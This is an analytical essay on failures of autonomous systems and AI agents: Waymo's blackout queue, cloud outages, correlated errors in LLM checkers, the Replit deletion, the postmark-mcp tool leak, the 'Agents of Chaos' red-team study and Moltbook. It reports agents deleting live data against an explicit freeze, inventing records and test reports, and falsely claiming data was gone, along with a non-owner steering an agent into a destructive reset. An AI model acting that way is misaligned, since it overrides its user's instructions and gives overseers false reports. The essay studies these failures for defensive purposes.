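It wasn't clear at first that a queue of requests had caused the delays. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts said they suspected that a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from their remote staff. An early Waymo statement, quoted in City AM's *Waymo’s Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch*, mentioned the outage's effect on "local connectivity". In its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests. The two explanations call for different remedies, because hiring more remote staff shortens a queue but doesn't help a car that can't reach them.

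Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said that its protocol was to get riders to their destinations first, and that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had proved too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons for waiting. The busiest hours for complaints came after the suspension. Ending the ride service did not take the cars off the streets, and those still moving had to get through the same dark junctions to park or reach a depot.

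The backlog also doesn't explain why the car outside the substation was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

### Whether a waiting car counts as level 4

Engineers usually classify driving systems by the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 the system must handle its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Waymo markets its robotaxis as level 4.

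In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the car's automation level depends on what it does while it waits for advice. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, level 4 is right. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The standard sets no minimum for how good a stopping place must be, and Smith has been pressing for one for four years.

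Waymo's filing supports his concern. In it, the company says that cars that have asked for confirmation at a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed". Waymo told Senator Markey that its software resolves most requests before anybody replies. That may still be true of other requests, but at a dark signal the cars evidently depended more on the reply. Waymo also notes that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the help was necessary.

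Level 3 isn't a perfect description, because it assumes that somebody can take over the driving, and Waymo's agents generally can't. Smith's more useful point is that a stop has to be judged by where it happens. The number of other cars stopped there also matters. Drivers can go round one robotaxi at a junction, but a Mission District resident told Fortune that he saw five crowding the junction outside his flat. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

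### A queue for seventy people

Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help, so the request rates here are illustrative. If the 70 agents who serve the whole fleet spend 30 seconds on each request, each agent can answer 120 an hour, and together they can answer 8,400. For 3,000 vehicles, that is 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour.

| Requests per hour | Requests per vehicle | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for a new request |
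|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.0 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 8,000 | 2.7 | About 12 | About 5 seconds |
| 9,000 | 3.0 | 600 | More than 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 1,600 | More than 11 minutes |

(The second row assumes that requests arrive at random. The last two ignore random variation and count only the excess over 8,400.)

Between the second and third rows, demand rises by an eighth and the wait goes from seconds to minutes. The agents catch up after every busy spell if demand is below 8,400 requests an hour, but above that they fall further behind for as long as the demand lasts. The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car doesn't usually send a second request, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

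The queue also takes time to clear after demand drops. If requests fall from 9,000 an hour back to 8,000, the agents can answer only 400 more than that each hour, so they need an hour and a half to clear the 600 waiting cars. This delay is a good argument for Koopman's view that Waymo should have acted earlier.

One city could cause this by itself. Suppose all 829 cars were in the blackout area at once, which overstates the load, and every other car in the fleet sent one request an hour. The agents could then answer about seven and a half requests an hour from each car in San Francisco. If those cars each sent a request about a dark signal more often than once every eight minutes, the backlog would grow and also delay cars in Phoenix or Austin, unless Waymo kept some agents free for them. Smith adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make the delays grow beyond what the staff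 shortage alone would cause. Stalled cars may also cause the cars behind them to send requests.

Figures for an average day wouldn't show any of this. If the fleet were overloaded for four hours a year, the agents would still keep up in more than 99.9 per cent of hours. Waymo's crash statistics don't show it either, because they don't count the delay to a patient when a car blocks an ambulance. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

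### Planning for the worst hour

Waymo has since reduced the number of requests its cars send. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there can cross with fewer confirmations. This is probably the cheapest remedy, since halving the requests in the example helps as much as doubling the staff. But it removes some of the human checking that Waymo had added as a precaution, and it covers only one kind of emergency.

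Marking a region as blacked out does not help with crowds or flooding, which later caused other failures. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, and others blocked streets afterward. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes the mayor's letter to the state: "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused service again in November after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

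Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge" for its fleet. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because "California loses power all the time." The city had already had a smaller warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

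California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A further law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), takes effect in July 2028. It will require companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions and, during a fleetwide failure, to tell local authorities where their cars are.

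An early version of that law would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often the cars request help. The objection is sound, because in the example the ratio would mean 1,000 remote workers, who could answer 40 requests per vehicle per hour, far more than an ordinary day needs. They still could not help if the phone network went down. A better rule would require each company to show how its fleet would cope with the worst hour the company can reasonably expect.

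The city wants something close to this, with emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants to know where the cars stopped and for how long, information Waymo treats as confidential. Koopman and Cummings similarly told Carrier Management (2025) that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

### When a cloud service fails

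Software agents rely on shared services at least as heavily as driverless cars do. On 20 October 2025, two months before the San Francisco power cut, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted thousands of websites and apps. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, attributed the outage to AWS.

Amazon's post-mortem traces the fault to the system that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. Three copies of a program made these updates independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the service would keep working if one copy failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which had finished its own update, then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up. That left the database with no addresses, so other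 programs couldn't find it. The fault arose from the way the redundant copies interacted.

Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but other services had trouble until the afternoon, some 14 hours after the outage began. One reason was a backlog similar to the queue in San Francisco. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had to re-establish contact with a huge number of machines, which took so long that requests expired and went back into the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system before it could recover.

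On 18 November 2025 there was an outage at Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to deliver their pages and filter out hostile traffic. According to its post-mortem, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query began to return duplicate entries. These doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads. The file exceeded a limit built into the software, which crashed around the world because Cloudflare sends the file to machines across its whole network. The worst of the outage lasted about three hours, and all systems were back to normal after nearly six.

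ChatGPT and Claude were both among the services that many people could not reach. A person who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both, even though different companies train the models. Using different models therefore does not show that two agents will fail independently. They may still share a cloud region, a traffic filter or a payment service, and this may first become apparent when both stop at the same time.

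### Three checkers with a shared weakness

Common-cause failure also affects the checks that people put on agents. Suppose the travel company with the overnight booking agent uses three other programs to review each purchase, and a bad purchase goes through only if all three miss it. Each misses one bad purchase in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is

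0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as an outdated list of baggage rules. The shared cause alone gives

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. The independent failures add less than one in a million to this. The system is about a thousand times less reliable than the first calculation suggested, though no single checker has become any worse. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the shared fraction.

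The company would do better to give one of its three checkers a different source of baggage rules than to buy a fourth checker. A fourth checker with the same weakness would leave the result at about one in 1,000, while halving the shared fraction would lower it to about one in 2,000.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

If the checkers are language models, the shared weakness may lie in the models themselves. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same errors, but larger and more accurate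 models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

The travel company can't use the 60 per cent figure directly in the calculation about the three checkers, because the figure covers only questions that both models had already failed. The company needs to know how often the second checker fails when the first one does. Some of the agreement between accurate models may also come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, all the good models will give the same "wrong" answer. This seems unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

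*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina et al., 2025) measured the similarity between models, correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It too found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. It also found that a model acting as judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for differences in ability. A model that supervises another may therefore be least able to catch the errors the other model makes.

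Both papers tested models that are now old, so the exact figures may have changed. A company that wants to treat its checkers as independent should measure how often they fail together on its own tasks. It could plant a few hundred known errors among real purchases and count how many all three checkers miss. If that count is far higher than their separate failure rates would predict, the million-to-one figure is wrong.

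### Backups and safe stopping

One reply is that engineers have known about common-cause failures for decades and have ways to deal with them. Planes and power stations depend on shared systems and are still very safe. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. Waymo can also say that its cars crossed thousands of dark signals, and that most of those that stopped for longer eventually drove on. Waiting when unsure is safer than guessing, at least for people in the crossing.

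This reply is largely right. Dependence on shared infrastructure isn't a reason to give up on agents, just as it isn't a reason to give up on lifts. But a backup helps only if whatever disabled the original hasn't disabled the backup too, and if it has enough capacity for everyone who turns to it at once. On 20 December, Waymo's remote agents, its hotline and some of its depots all had problems on the same afternoon. Koopman's suggestion that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials is sensible because drills can reveal shared dependencies before a real disaster, such as an earthquake.

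For software agents, adding a different kind of check is often better than adding another model. A fixed spending limit at the bank can't check whether a purchase follows a baggage rule, but it works regardless of how the rule is worded. It will block any purchase above the limit, even if all three checkers approve it.

Agents also have to be designed to stop safely. The traveller loses only time if the booking agent's connection fails before it pays, but if the connection fails after payment and before the airline confirms the seat, a restarted agent may see no ticket and buy another. Programmers can prevent this by giving each purchase a unique number, so that the payment service recognises and refuses a repeat. The traveller may still have to ring the airline to find out whether there is a seat, and an outage that stops many agents at once may leave many travellers ringing at the same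 time.

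## Tools and permissions: a deleted database and an altered email tool

When an outage takes away one of an agent's tools, the agent usually stops and somebody notices. An agent whose tools all work can still do damage, depending on what the tools can reach and who can change them. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In September 2025, an email tool began sending copies of messages to an outsider after an update, and the agents using it carried on as before.

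### The Replit deletion

Replit's service builds and runs software from instructions in plain English, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with it and posting about his progress. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype that had taken a few hours to build. On 18 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He then found that it had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

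Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" before this happened. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the standing instruction was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." By SaaStr's own account, Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register connects those warnings with a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it isn't certain which order Lemkin repeated, but the agent had clearly been told not to make changes.

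When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence.

The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data, because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

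Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a 20 July post that NDTV reproduced. He wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised a refund and an investigation. Most of the public detail still comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages, and the agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

### What belongs to the model and what to the product

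The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. Software teams normally enforce a freeze by removing permission to make changes, so that a forbidden command fails no matter who issues it. SaaStr found that Replit's design had no way to do this. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

SaaStr had also assumed that the test and live versions of its app used separate databases. They shared one, and the agent had direct access to it while building and testing.

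| Fact | Model or product | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran a destructive command during a freeze | Model | More reliable obedience to instructions |
| The command reached live records | Product | Separate databases |
| Nothing enforced the freeze | Product | A setting that blocks changes |
| The agent invented records and test reports | Model | More honest reporting |
| The agent denied that rollback was possible | Both | A model that admits ignorance, or access to the manual |
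| Rollback worked | Product | Nothing needed changing |

The fifth row is mixed because the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as Masad acknowledged in a post quoted by TechTarget, but the model still presented a guess as a fact. Replit also chose the model and connected it to the database, so assigning a failure to the model doesn't clear the company.

### What Replit changed

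Within days, Masad announced that test and live databases would be separated automatically, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. In August, Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced that the agent could now read the company's documentation.

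According to Replit's current documentation, the test and live databases are kept separate through a setting that holds the address of the database a program uses. The setting points to the test database in the agent's sessions and to the live one in the published app. The agent can read a copy of the live data but can't modify the original. If the model ran the same command by mistake today, it would erase test data.

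The agent can still affect the live data when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies any changes the agent has made to the structure of the test database, such as removing a column. Replit first warns about changes that could delete data, offers a trial on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost. The protection therefore depends partly on users reading warnings carefully when they are eager to publish. Some older apps, which users had made by copying other apps, also continued to share a database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

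In September 2025, Replit added an "Autonomy Level" setting that ranges from Low, where the agent only carries out a list of tasks, to Max, which offers "completely autonomous planning" (Replit, 2025). The user chooses how self-directed the agent is, while Replit separately decides what the agent can access. An agent on Max cannot modify the live database, whereas in July an agent told to do nothing could delete it.

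Lemkin was fortunate that the backup survived. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a founder who posts as lifeof_jer, describes a later case in which a coding agent deleted both a live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the hosting company. The founder blames failures at two vendors as well as the agent's action. The backups did not protect the data because a single permission was enough to delete them along with the database.

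### An email tool that changed after installation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools. Programs called MCP servers provide tools and their descriptions. The application passes these descriptions to the model and carries out the tool calls the model selects.

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the public library from which programmers install JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a version released two days later added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Postmark counted 15 earlier versions,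 which had worked as users expected.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email an invoice to a client. The model selects the email tool and fills in the client's address, the subject and the text. Both the earlier and the altered versions of the tool send the message to the client and report success, but the altered version also sends it to a hidden recipient. The request, the model and its call are the same in both cases. As Koi Security, the company that discovered the alteration, points out, the AI sees only a working email tool. Someone who reviewed a complete record of the model's actions would find nothing wrong either. The evidence was in the email logs, which Postmark told users to check.

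Koi estimated that the tool was leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Koi calls this a guess, and it rests largely on the assumption that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi, which sells software for screening such packages, also warns of tools that work normally for months before turning malicious, though this one took two days. More usefully, Koi points out that installed copies kept working, and kept leaking emails, after the developer deleted the package from npm.

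### How often tools change

Malicious updates like this seem to be rare, but other changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed the description, packages or network addresses they advertised. In 40.6 per cent, the meaning or destination had changed while the identifying names stayed the same. 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host under the same name, a change that MCP does not report to people who have already installed the server.

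If a company picked ten of these servers at random, the chance that at least one had moved to a different host would be

1 − (1 − 0.042)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three, assuming the moves are independent. For silent changes in general it would be over 99 per cent.

Most of these changes may well be harmless, since even rewriting a description counts as a change. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner, but only 56 per cent of the warnings that Kraishan checked by hand were real. Larger and older projects also had more warnings, so the changes may not be the cause. But these figures leave out the most worrying kind of change, because the registry keeps no record of what a server's individual tools do. An alteration hidden in the code, like the one to postmark-mcp, could leave the advertised details unchanged.

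### A request from someone other than the owner

People can also redirect an agent without changing any of its parts. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each had a Discord account and its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, and most also managed email.

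One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash looked for alternatives and offered what it called a "nuclear" option, resetting its whole email setup. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

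Shapira and colleagues note that both the model's provider and the agent's owner shape its choices. They ask who is responsible when the values these two have given it conflict, but leave the question open. Natalie asked for the harmful action and confirmed it. Chris had given the agent broad permissions but no way to delete an individual email. Moonshot's model labelled the reset drastic and then carried it out. Each of them could have prevented the outcome, though Natalie is an unusual culprit because her job was to look for weaknesses.

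Ash asked a person before doing something destructive, as many safety guidelines recommend, but it asked the person who wanted the destruction, not the one whose email was at stake. An approval step needs to specify whose approval counts. Ash also lacked a tool for deleting a single message, and giving it one would have been safer than leaving it to improvise with the command line. Taking tools away from an agent doesn't always make it safer if it keeps a more powerful one.

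These agents were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. People started most of their actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them work on a schedule, even when told to act autonomously. Some of this was due to bugs. An agent that mostly waits for instructions can still do damage if it accepts them from anyone.

### Testing the combination

Testing the model alone would have missed part of the problem in all of these cases. Replit could have found its problem by running the agent with its real permissions on a database of invented customers, declaring a freeze, and making some queries come back empty. The testers would then check the database itself, because the agent's report might be wrong. For an email assistant, they would have it send messages to mailboxes they control and check the mail server's log for unexpected recipients. For an agent like Ash,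 they would have a stranger ask it to do something destructive.

Passing a safety test shows only that the tested combination of model, tools and permissions passed. A new model may use an old permission differently, and a new version of a tool may handle the same call differently. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten tools with two versions each give 1,024. A deployer can instead pin each part, meaning fix its version, and repeat a short set of tests before accepting a change. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to an earlier version would have avoided the leak.

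Pinning delays security fixes, and it does not work for tools that run on the supplier's own computers, because the supplier can change the code without releasing a new version. For those tools, the deployer has to repeat the tests on a schedule and watch their results between tests.

Deployers also need a record of who supplied each part, which version is in use, what it can reach and who can change it. Recording the supplier of postmark-mcp would have shown, before any email leaked, that its publisher on npm wasn't Postmark. The record also helps explain failures. Quinn, another agent in *Agents of Chaos*, repeatedly stopped partway through answers about Hong Kong politics with the message "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues traced this to the model provider's service. An owner who didn't know which company ran the model might have spent days looking for a bug in the harness.

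### Where a deployer's control ends

Not every deployer can do all this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the country's industry department in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance applies to their agents. It focuses on failures between agents, but the tiers are also useful for tools.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. For example, the travel company with an overnight booking agent and three checkers can hold all four fixed while it tests a change. Under federated governance, several organisations work under agreed rules. If the travel company joins a marketplace where airlines run their own agents, it can no longer test an airline's agent whenever it likes, but the rules could require airlines to announce changes. In an open environment, the booking agent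 deals with unknown agents on the internet, and nobody has to announce changes. The company can still limit what its own agent spends and discloses, check the bookings afterwards, or choose not to deploy the agent there.

The Replit case is closest to the first tier, although Replit was in control, not its customer SaaStr. Replit ran the harness and the databases and set the permissions, so it could start fixing the problem within days. SaaStr could only repeat its instructions and complain in public. The postmark-mcp case is closer to the third tier. Once the package had spread, neither Postmark nor npm could remove it from other people's machines, so each user had to find out about the problem and uninstall the package.

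### What a more careful model would have prevented

This focus on permissions understates the model's part in both incidents. Lemkin gave a clear order, and a model that obeyed it would not have deleted the database, however badly Replit had set up the access. A more careful model in Ash's position would have asked Chris, or suggested, as Shapira and colleagues do, that Natalie change her password. The model's part is even greater in the invented records and false test reports, which separate databases would not have prevented. A deployer choosing between two models should find out which one breaks a freeze less often.

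But even a careful model can do harm if it lacks information. SaaStr itself did not know that its test and live data were in the same place. If Lemkin had lifted the freeze and asked for a clean test database, a careful and obedient model might have erased the live records by mistake.

In another *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher complained about privacy to get one concession after another from Ash. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but the harness kept delivering messages and Ash kept answering them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that, without a mute function, Ash would have failed even with perfect judgment.

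The objection fails for the altered email tool because the model had nothing to notice. A capable model might well have found the extra line by reviewing the new code before installation, but somebody would have had to set up that review and give the model the power to block the update.

Even where a better model helps, restricting permissions can prevent more damage. Suppose a model breaks a freeze on changes once in 1,000 sessions, and a service runs 100,000 such sessions a year. With access to live data, the model could delete 100 databases a year. A model ten times as reliable would reduce that number to 10, but removing permission to change live data would reduce it to zero with either model. The coding agent that erased a database and its backups in nine seconds was running Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026.

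## Moltbook: people behind a social network for AI agents

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on the OpenClaw harness and mostly waited for people to write to them. In late January 2026, thousands of other OpenClaw agents began writing to each other on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant for AI agents only. People could read the site, but it had no button for them to post. An OpenClaw agent belonging to Matt Schlicht supposedly wrote the site's code (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*). In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 44,411 posts by the end of January, and 12,684 agents that had posted or started a community.

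Some of the posts became famous. One agent posted about whether it was experiencing something or "just executing instructions". Others announced a religion called Crustafarianism. One of its five tenets, listed in The Common Reader's *Moltbook*, is "The heartbeat is prayer", which refers to the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent. Other posts included manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and talk of a secret language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, was nearly as impressed. Researchers used similar language at first. Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as operating "with high autonomy and minimal oversight".

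### Who owned the agents

The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open, so that anyone on the internet could read and change it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents but listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

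The ratio measures ownership of the agents, not who wrote the posts. Someone with 88 agents might dictate every word, or start them and never look again. Most of the 1.5 million agents had probably never posted anything, given how few posts Jiang and colleagues found.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that owners' instructions ranged from "Post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy out. He reasons that people can't have written all of it, because too many comments appeared too quickly. DW turned this into the claim that none of the posts could be copied text, which doesn't follow, because a few thousand dictated posts would be easy to produce and might be the ones that people shared. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from human marketing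 accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use timing to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents made on a schedule. Moltbook's instructions told agents to visit every four hours or more, so an agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals. A person will prompt an agent irregularly, such as three times in an evening and then not until after work the next day.

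Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Here are two accounts that both post every four hours on average:

| Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.1, 12, 0.5, 7, 0.4 | 4 | 4.76 | 1.19 |

In the first row, the gaps differ from the mean by 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 hours. The squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by the number of gaps, 5, and taking the square root gives 0.63, and dividing that by the mean gap of 4 hours gives 0.16. Because the measure is relative to the mean, an agent that posts every hour and one that posts every six hours can both score close to zero.

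Li labelled accounts below 0.5 autonomous, those above 1 human-influenced and those in between mixed. The calculation used only posts, since an agent may reply to a comment at any time. It needed at least five posts, which only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had. Of these, 15.3 per cent were regular (below 0.5), 54.8 per cent irregular (above 1) and 29.9 per cent in between.

### Where the viral themes began

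Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six themes and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site at the start of February.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of content | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
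| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li's most quoted finding is that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But regular accounts were rare, and only four of the first accounts had a known timing. If Li had picked four classifiable accounts at random, the chance of finding no regular one among them would have been

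0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51,

so the finding is about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

The falls in popularity are also hard to interpret. Li takes the sevenfold fall in hostile posts as evidence that people had been behind them. But Li attributes the almost fourfold fall in "my human" to a disruption to the site's automatic suggestions, because Moltbook's instructions had invited agents to "share something you helped your human with today". Jokes also lose their appeal over time, and promotional posts grew after the restart, which would shrink the share of everything else.

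The consciousness theme shows how uncertain the origins are. Li traces it to a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and thinks its sophistication suggests "careful human composition". But by 2026 any good model could write a post like that. The post probably came from an account called Dominus, since Lewis cites a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". Lewis also found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which is faster than anyone can type. A person could still have chosen the subject of the original post.

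Li's evidence of manipulation is stronger for comments. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Their comments make up only about 3 per cent of the 3.86 million that appeared over the full fortnight, most of which Li did not collect. Li infers that one person ran all four accounts, but acknowledges that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against this. Whoever was responsible, the accounts were both automated and directed by a human, because a script posted the comments and somebody ran it to flood the site.

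### Irregular machines and regular people

Lewis accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of a timer, but not that irregular posting is good evidence of a person. An agent may wake early because another agent has mentioned it, or late because the site has limited its requests. Its owner may have shut the laptop or run out of credit with the model's provider. The agent may also check the site without posting. If it wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits, its coefficient of variation will be about 0.71, which puts it in Li's mixed group.

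*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes Moltbook agents that the researchers themselves set to run every 20 minutes. When some sessions hit server or site limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, occasionally at a different pace. These restarts would make the timing look more human, although nobody was telling the agents what to write.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts over a longer period and found that 99 were irregular. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient without a person typing. The study counted comments as well as posts, so its figure doesn't directly contradict Li's, but it shows that software can be very irregular.

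They also found that on 5 February, midway through Li's two-week study period, Moltbook changed its instructions from telling agents to visit every few hours to telling them to visit every 30 minutes. An agent that obeyed perfectly and posted on every visit could leave ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour. Its coefficient would be 1.17, so Li would class it as human-influenced.

The opposite error is also possible, as Li acknowledges. An owner can schedule an advertisement for every four hours, and the account will look autonomous. Even without deception, the schedule comes from people, since the owner installs the timer and Moltbook suggests the interval. At best the coefficient shows whether somebody intervened in the timing of the posts, not who chose the words.

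Other evidence might have settled the matter, but Li's results differ between the two versions of the paper. In the first, dated 7 February, Li reported that content and ownership "converged" with timing. For example, the share of agents whose owners had no Twitter followers rose from 18 per cent among the most regular accounts to 29 per cent among the most irregular. In the second, dated five days later and covering more data, neither had a significant association with timing. Li now argues that this independence is informative because each signal captures a different aspect of behaviour. That may be true, but if the agreement in the first version supported the method, its absence in the second should count against it.

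### What the shutdown shows

Without those checks, Li relies mainly on evidence from the shutdown. After Wiz's discovery, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login token. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that agents run by people came back first.

The second version's own overall figure is 54.8 per cent. The 36.9 per cent comes from the first version, which covered fewer days and accepted accounts with only three posts. Using the newer figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. That difference may still be wrong, because Li apparently didn't recalculate the 87.7 per cent under the new rules. It appears in both versions with an identical test statistic.

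A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten such gaps give a coefficient of 0, but adding one 44-hour gap for the shutdown raises it to about 1.5. Li removed gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. An agent that posted regularly before the shutdown and returned promptly afterwards could therefore count as human-influenced because of the shutdown, which was supposed to test the classification.

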